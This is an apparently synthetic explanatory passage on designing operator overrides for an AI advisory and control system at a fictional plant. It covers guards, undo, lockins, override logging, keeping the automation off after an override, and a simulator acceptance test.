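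Even when accepting and rejecting take the same number of clicks, rejecting is slightly harder, because operators who accept nearly every recommendation may click "accept" out of habit. O'Hara and Fleger call this a capture error: a frequent action takes the place of a rare one that starts the same way. They recommend making similar options look different and keeping them apart. The two buttons at pump B could sit at opposite ends of the banner and be labeled with their results, "Stop pump B" and "Keep pump B running". These labels are harder to confuse than "accept" and "reject", which look the same for every recommendation.

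Overriding a system can also have consequences for the operator long after the click. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, points out that people may avoid overriding a system because they fear what will happen to them if it turns out to have been right. It describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support job seekers received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

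A plant could create the same pressure by investigating every rejection and no acceptances. Reviewing a random sample of both would be fairer and would also find wrong recommendations that operators accepted.

### Guards, confirmation and undo

Operators may trigger a single-action override by accident, so designers can add a cover, require them to hold the button down, ask for confirmation or provide an undo function.

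No known experiment has measured how much time these protections add in a control room. Apart from the one second for the cover, which is a guess, the times below are estimates from the keystroke-level model and assume the computer takes one second to respond.

| Protection | Extra time per override | Errors it can prevent or correct | Errors it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover over a physical button | About 1 second | Bumps, snagged sleeves, falling objects | Deliberate but mistaken overrides |
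| Holding the button for one second | About 0.8 seconds | Bumps and stray clicks | Deliberate but mistaken overrides |
| Confirmation | About 3.7 seconds | Stray clicks and some wrong choices | Mistakes the operator is sure about, and clicks made out of habit |
| Undo | None unless needed | Any error the operator notices in time | Unnoticed errors and irreversible actions |

In the tank example, 14% of overrides came too late when operators had a plain button and 60 seconds to act. Requiring a one-second hold adds about half a percentage point, and requiring a confirmation adds 2.5 points, or 25 more late overrides in every 1,000 real ones. The confirmation would be worth having only if the accidental overrides it prevented would have done more harm than those 25 late ones.

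Confirmation also has limited effect because the question appears just after the operator has made a choice, while they are still happy with it. The NRC study notes that operators may confirm that they want the action without noticing that they have selected the wrong object. For example, an operator who means to reject the advice about pump B but has opened the item about pump A may read "Reject this recommendation?" and click "yes". A better question would name the result, as in "Keep pump A running?", but even this won't help if operators learn to click through it without reading.

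Holding a button adds less delay and is still a single movement. Its main weakness is that an operator in a hurry may let go too early and assume the override has worked, so the button should show progress, for instance with a ring that fills. A covered button is slightly slower than a true single-action override because lifting the cover is a separate movement. A rim around the button can prevent many of the same accidental presses without adding a movement.

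Undo is the best protection when the first action does little immediate harm. An operator who accidentally rejects the advice about pump B can still click "Stop pump B" a few seconds later. However, people come to rely on undo and take more risks when they have it. O'Hara and Fleger therefore say undo should be consistently available, and warn that an undo function that fails can be worse than none. The undo option should disappear from the screen when the action can no longer be undone.

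The designer can also make accepting a recommendation reversible. If the software waits five seconds after the operator clicks "Stop pump B" before sending the command, the operator can correct a wrong click. This delay is too long where a machine has to stop immediately, but emergency protection should handle those cases.

### Protection is harder to defeat than advice

Making every override easy can be dangerous, as the Three Mile Island accident showed. O'Hara and Fleger list emergency core cooling among the exceptions to their rule that operators should be able to stop automation.

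A lockin keeps an operation going by preventing people from ending it too early. At the fictional plant, a lockin could keep emergency water flowing into an overheated vessel until the vessel's temperature had been below 60°C for ten minutes. The display should state which operation the lockin is keeping going and how to cancel the lockin.

However, operators should almost always be able to override a protection. O'Hara and Fleger warn that safety can suffer when they can't, because a normally undesirable action may be the only way to solve an unusual problem. For example, if the emergency water were flooding a room with live electrical equipment, the crew might need to stop it before the ten minutes were up. Two people could then cancel the lockin by turning separate keys. This takes longer than pressing a button, but it makes both of them consider the decision.

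| What the operator wants to override | What it takes |
| --- | --- |
| A recommendation, such as stopping pump B | One click |
| AI control of normal equipment, such as the cooling valve | One press of a desk button, held for a second |
| Emergency protection, such as flooding the vessel | Safe readings for ten minutes, or two people with keys |

The three levels need separate controls. A button that turns off the AI should have no connection to the emergency water, so that an operator who distrusts the AI cannot disable protection by mistake.

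An AI system might also recommend shutting off the emergency water. If the operator could accept this with one click, they would bypass the lock-in that keeps the water running. Accepting a recommendation should therefore never be easier than giving the same command by hand.

### The log comes first and the reason later

Even if operators no longer have to type a reason for rejecting a recommendation, the software can record most of what an investigator needs: the recommendation, the data behind it, what was on the screen, every click, and the state of the plant before and after. O'Hara and Fleger already require automatic logging when an interlock or lockin activates, and the same requirement could apply to every override.

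The software can record everything except why the operator refused. It can ask for the reason once the plant is steady, and remind the operator before the shift ends. A short list of common reasons, such as "sensor under maintenance" or "other readings disagree", makes answering quick, and a text box can cover the rest.

An operator who explains the override at the end of the shift may already know whether the bearing failed, and may unconsciously adapt the explanation to the outcome. Asking within half an hour would reduce this problem but not remove it. A reason typed during the countdown isn't necessarily more honest, and the operator may just type "x".

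Operators can also become reluctant to refuse recommendations if managers use the logs mainly to assign blame. Before installing the software, a plant should decide who may read the log and why.

### The automation lets go and stays off

An operator needs to know whether an override has worked. A button that lights up when pressed shows only that it was pressed. O'Hara and Fleger require feedback on both the receipt of a command and the completion of the resulting action. At pump B, the banner could first change to "Blocking automatic stop", then to "Automatic stop blocked, pump B running" once the control system had confirmed the block. The second message should depend on a measurement from the pump, such as its speed or flow.

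The 1978 version of the aviation rule on autopilots, reproduced in FAA's *14 CFR 25.1329* (2022), required an indication of the autopilot's current mode when it was following navigation equipment, and did not accept the position of the selector switch as that indication. Garmin's *Basic Autopilot Operation*, the manual for one modern autopilot, describes how the pilot disconnects it by pressing and releasing a button on the control stick or yoke, after which a message on the main display confirms the disconnection.

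An override can also fail. The autopilot rule requires manufacturers to assess what happens if the autopilot does not disconnect on command, and the table of contents of the FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1329-1C*, has a separate entry for alternative means of disconnecting it. In a control room, the screen with the "reject" button may freeze. A desk button wired directly to the control system, bypassing the AI software and the screen, gives the operator a second way to stop the AI. O'Hara and Fleger mention reports of the opposite fault, in which touchscreen buttons still worked after the picture had gone, so someone touching a blank screen could send a command.

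The automation should stay off until someone turns it back on, which MCAS on the 737 MAX did not do. Under ISO 13850, resetting an emergency stop must not by itself restart the machine. O'Hara and Fleger have a similar rule for interlocks, that an action must not start automatically when the condition that blocked it clears.

An override is harder to keep in force with adaptive automation, which changes how much it does by itself, for example when the operator's workload rises. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) found that the NRC's guidance was insufficient for reviewing the conditions that trigger such changes. An operator might restrict an AI system to giving advice during an emergency, and the system might then measure a high workload and take control again. A rule that lets the software reduce its own authority after an override, but not increase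 it, would prevent this.

After an operator rejects a recommendation, the AI should raise it again only on new evidence. If the operator rejects the advice about pump B and the bearing does begin to fail an hour later, a rising bearing temperature would justify repeating the advice. The banner should show what has changed, and the AI should then wait for the operator's consent. If the AI could repeat its advice without new evidence, operators would have to reject the same false alarm every few minutes, and might eventually accept it to make it go away.

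The next shift also needs to know about the override. An operator who comes on duty at 3 p.m. may assume that the software will stop a failing pump unless the display still shows that someone blocked this function in the morning.

### The pump B procedure, redesigned

The redesigned procedure leaves the operator a single step during the countdown.

| Old step | New design |
| --- | --- |
| Open the advice panel | The banner appears in a fixed strip on every workstation |
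| Open the item about pump B | The banner shows the vibration trend and any current work on the pump |
| Choose "reject" | The operator clicks "Keep pump B running" |
| Type a reason | The software logs the rejection and asks for the reason later |
| Confirm in a dialogue box | No confirmation, but the operator can still stop the pump at any time |

By the keystroke-level model, the click takes

1.35 (think) + 1.1 (point) + 0.2 (click) = 2.65 seconds,

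compared with about 22 seconds for the old procedure.

The second row may matter more than the saved clicks. With the trend and the maintenance work on the banner, the operator can see that the reading jumped when the work began, without having to remember the technician or open another page. If the plant keeps its maintenance list on a computer, the AI should also use it to hold back advice that relies on a sensor under repair. But the list may be out of date, so the operator still needs the button.

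That morning, the banner appears at 9:14. The operator notices it after 8 seconds, reads it, sees that the technician is working on the sensor and clicks "Keep pump B running" after 19 seconds. A second later the control system confirms the block without pump B ever having stopped, and the banner shrinks to a line showing the time and the operator's name. When the technician has finished and the sensor reads normally, the operator clicks "Allow automatic stop".

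While the block is in place, the software will not protect the bearing. The operator can watch the bearing's temperature, which a different sensor measures, and stop the pump by hand. If nobody could do this, the plant would need a temporary vibration sensor or a scheduled switch to a spare pump before the technician started work.

Holding down a physical button on the desk for a second turns off all AI control at once, after which the AI can only give advice. The cooling valve keeps its last setting for a moment, and then the older automatic controller takes over from that setting. The button does not affect emergency protection.

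The plant may not need a countdown. If vibration damages a bearing over hours rather than seconds, the software can wait for the operator's consent and sound a louder alarm if nobody responds. The countdown is justified only if a missed failure would do more harm than a wrongly stopped pump.

### An acceptance test

Before the redesigned banner goes into use, the plant can test it in a simulator with 12 of its own operators. This is an acceptance test, so it only has to show whether the design is good enough and doesn't need to compare it with another. The numbers below are a proposal, since none of the standards sets them.

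| Part | What happens | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Each operator rejects five recommendations on request | All 60 rejections take effect within 5 seconds |
| Judgement | Each operator receives 50 recommendations, 5 of them wrong | Operators reject at least 54 of the 60 wrong ones within 25 seconds, and at most 27 of the 540 right ones |
| Handover | Operators turn off the AI in 20 different plant conditions | The vessel's temperature changes by no more than 2°C in ten minutes without further action |
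| Staying off | The false vibration reading continues for 30 minutes after a rejection | The AI never stops the pump |
| Failure | The screen freezes during ten countdowns | The desk button blocks the stop every time |

The speed test checks only the control, because the operators already know what to do. A design that was late once in every 20 rejections would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.95⁶⁰).

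The judgement test covers everything from noticing the banner to blocking the stop. Its limit is 25 seconds, which leaves five seconds of the 30-second veto window to correct a wrong click. The wrong recommendations should include some caused by stuck sensors, some by facts missing from the AI's data, and some that propose correct actions with harmful side effects. Nobody tells the operators which recommendations are wrong or how many to expect. At one recommendation every three minutes, each operator needs two and a half hours to finish the test.

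Testers should set the pass mark in advance and know how strict it is. The table shows how often designs of different quality would reach 54 out of 60 if responses were independent.

| Share of wrong recommendations that operators would reject in the long run | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 3% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 97% |

A design that passes is very probably better than 80%, but the test will also fail many designs that are at 90%. Responses from the same operator are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The plant should look at each operator's results, because six misses by one operator may call for training, while one miss each by six operators suggests a problem with the display.

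A design fails if operators reject more than 5% of correct recommendations. Without this limit, a design could pass simply because operators refuse everything. The limit would be far too high if a needless refusal could destroy expensive equipment.

Even a design that passes may let through one wrong recommendation in ten, so the plant has to show that its emergency protection can handle the result. For pump B, this means the vessel must survive the pump being wrongly stopped, without anyone intervening.

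If operators pass the speed test but fail the judgement test, the designers should improve the evidence on the banner, lengthen the veto window or switch to management by consent, because a better button will not help. If the log shows that operators often decide correctly but click too late, a longer window may be enough.

A new version of the AI can make different mistakes, so the plant should repeat the judgement test after each major update, using real errors from the new version where possible.
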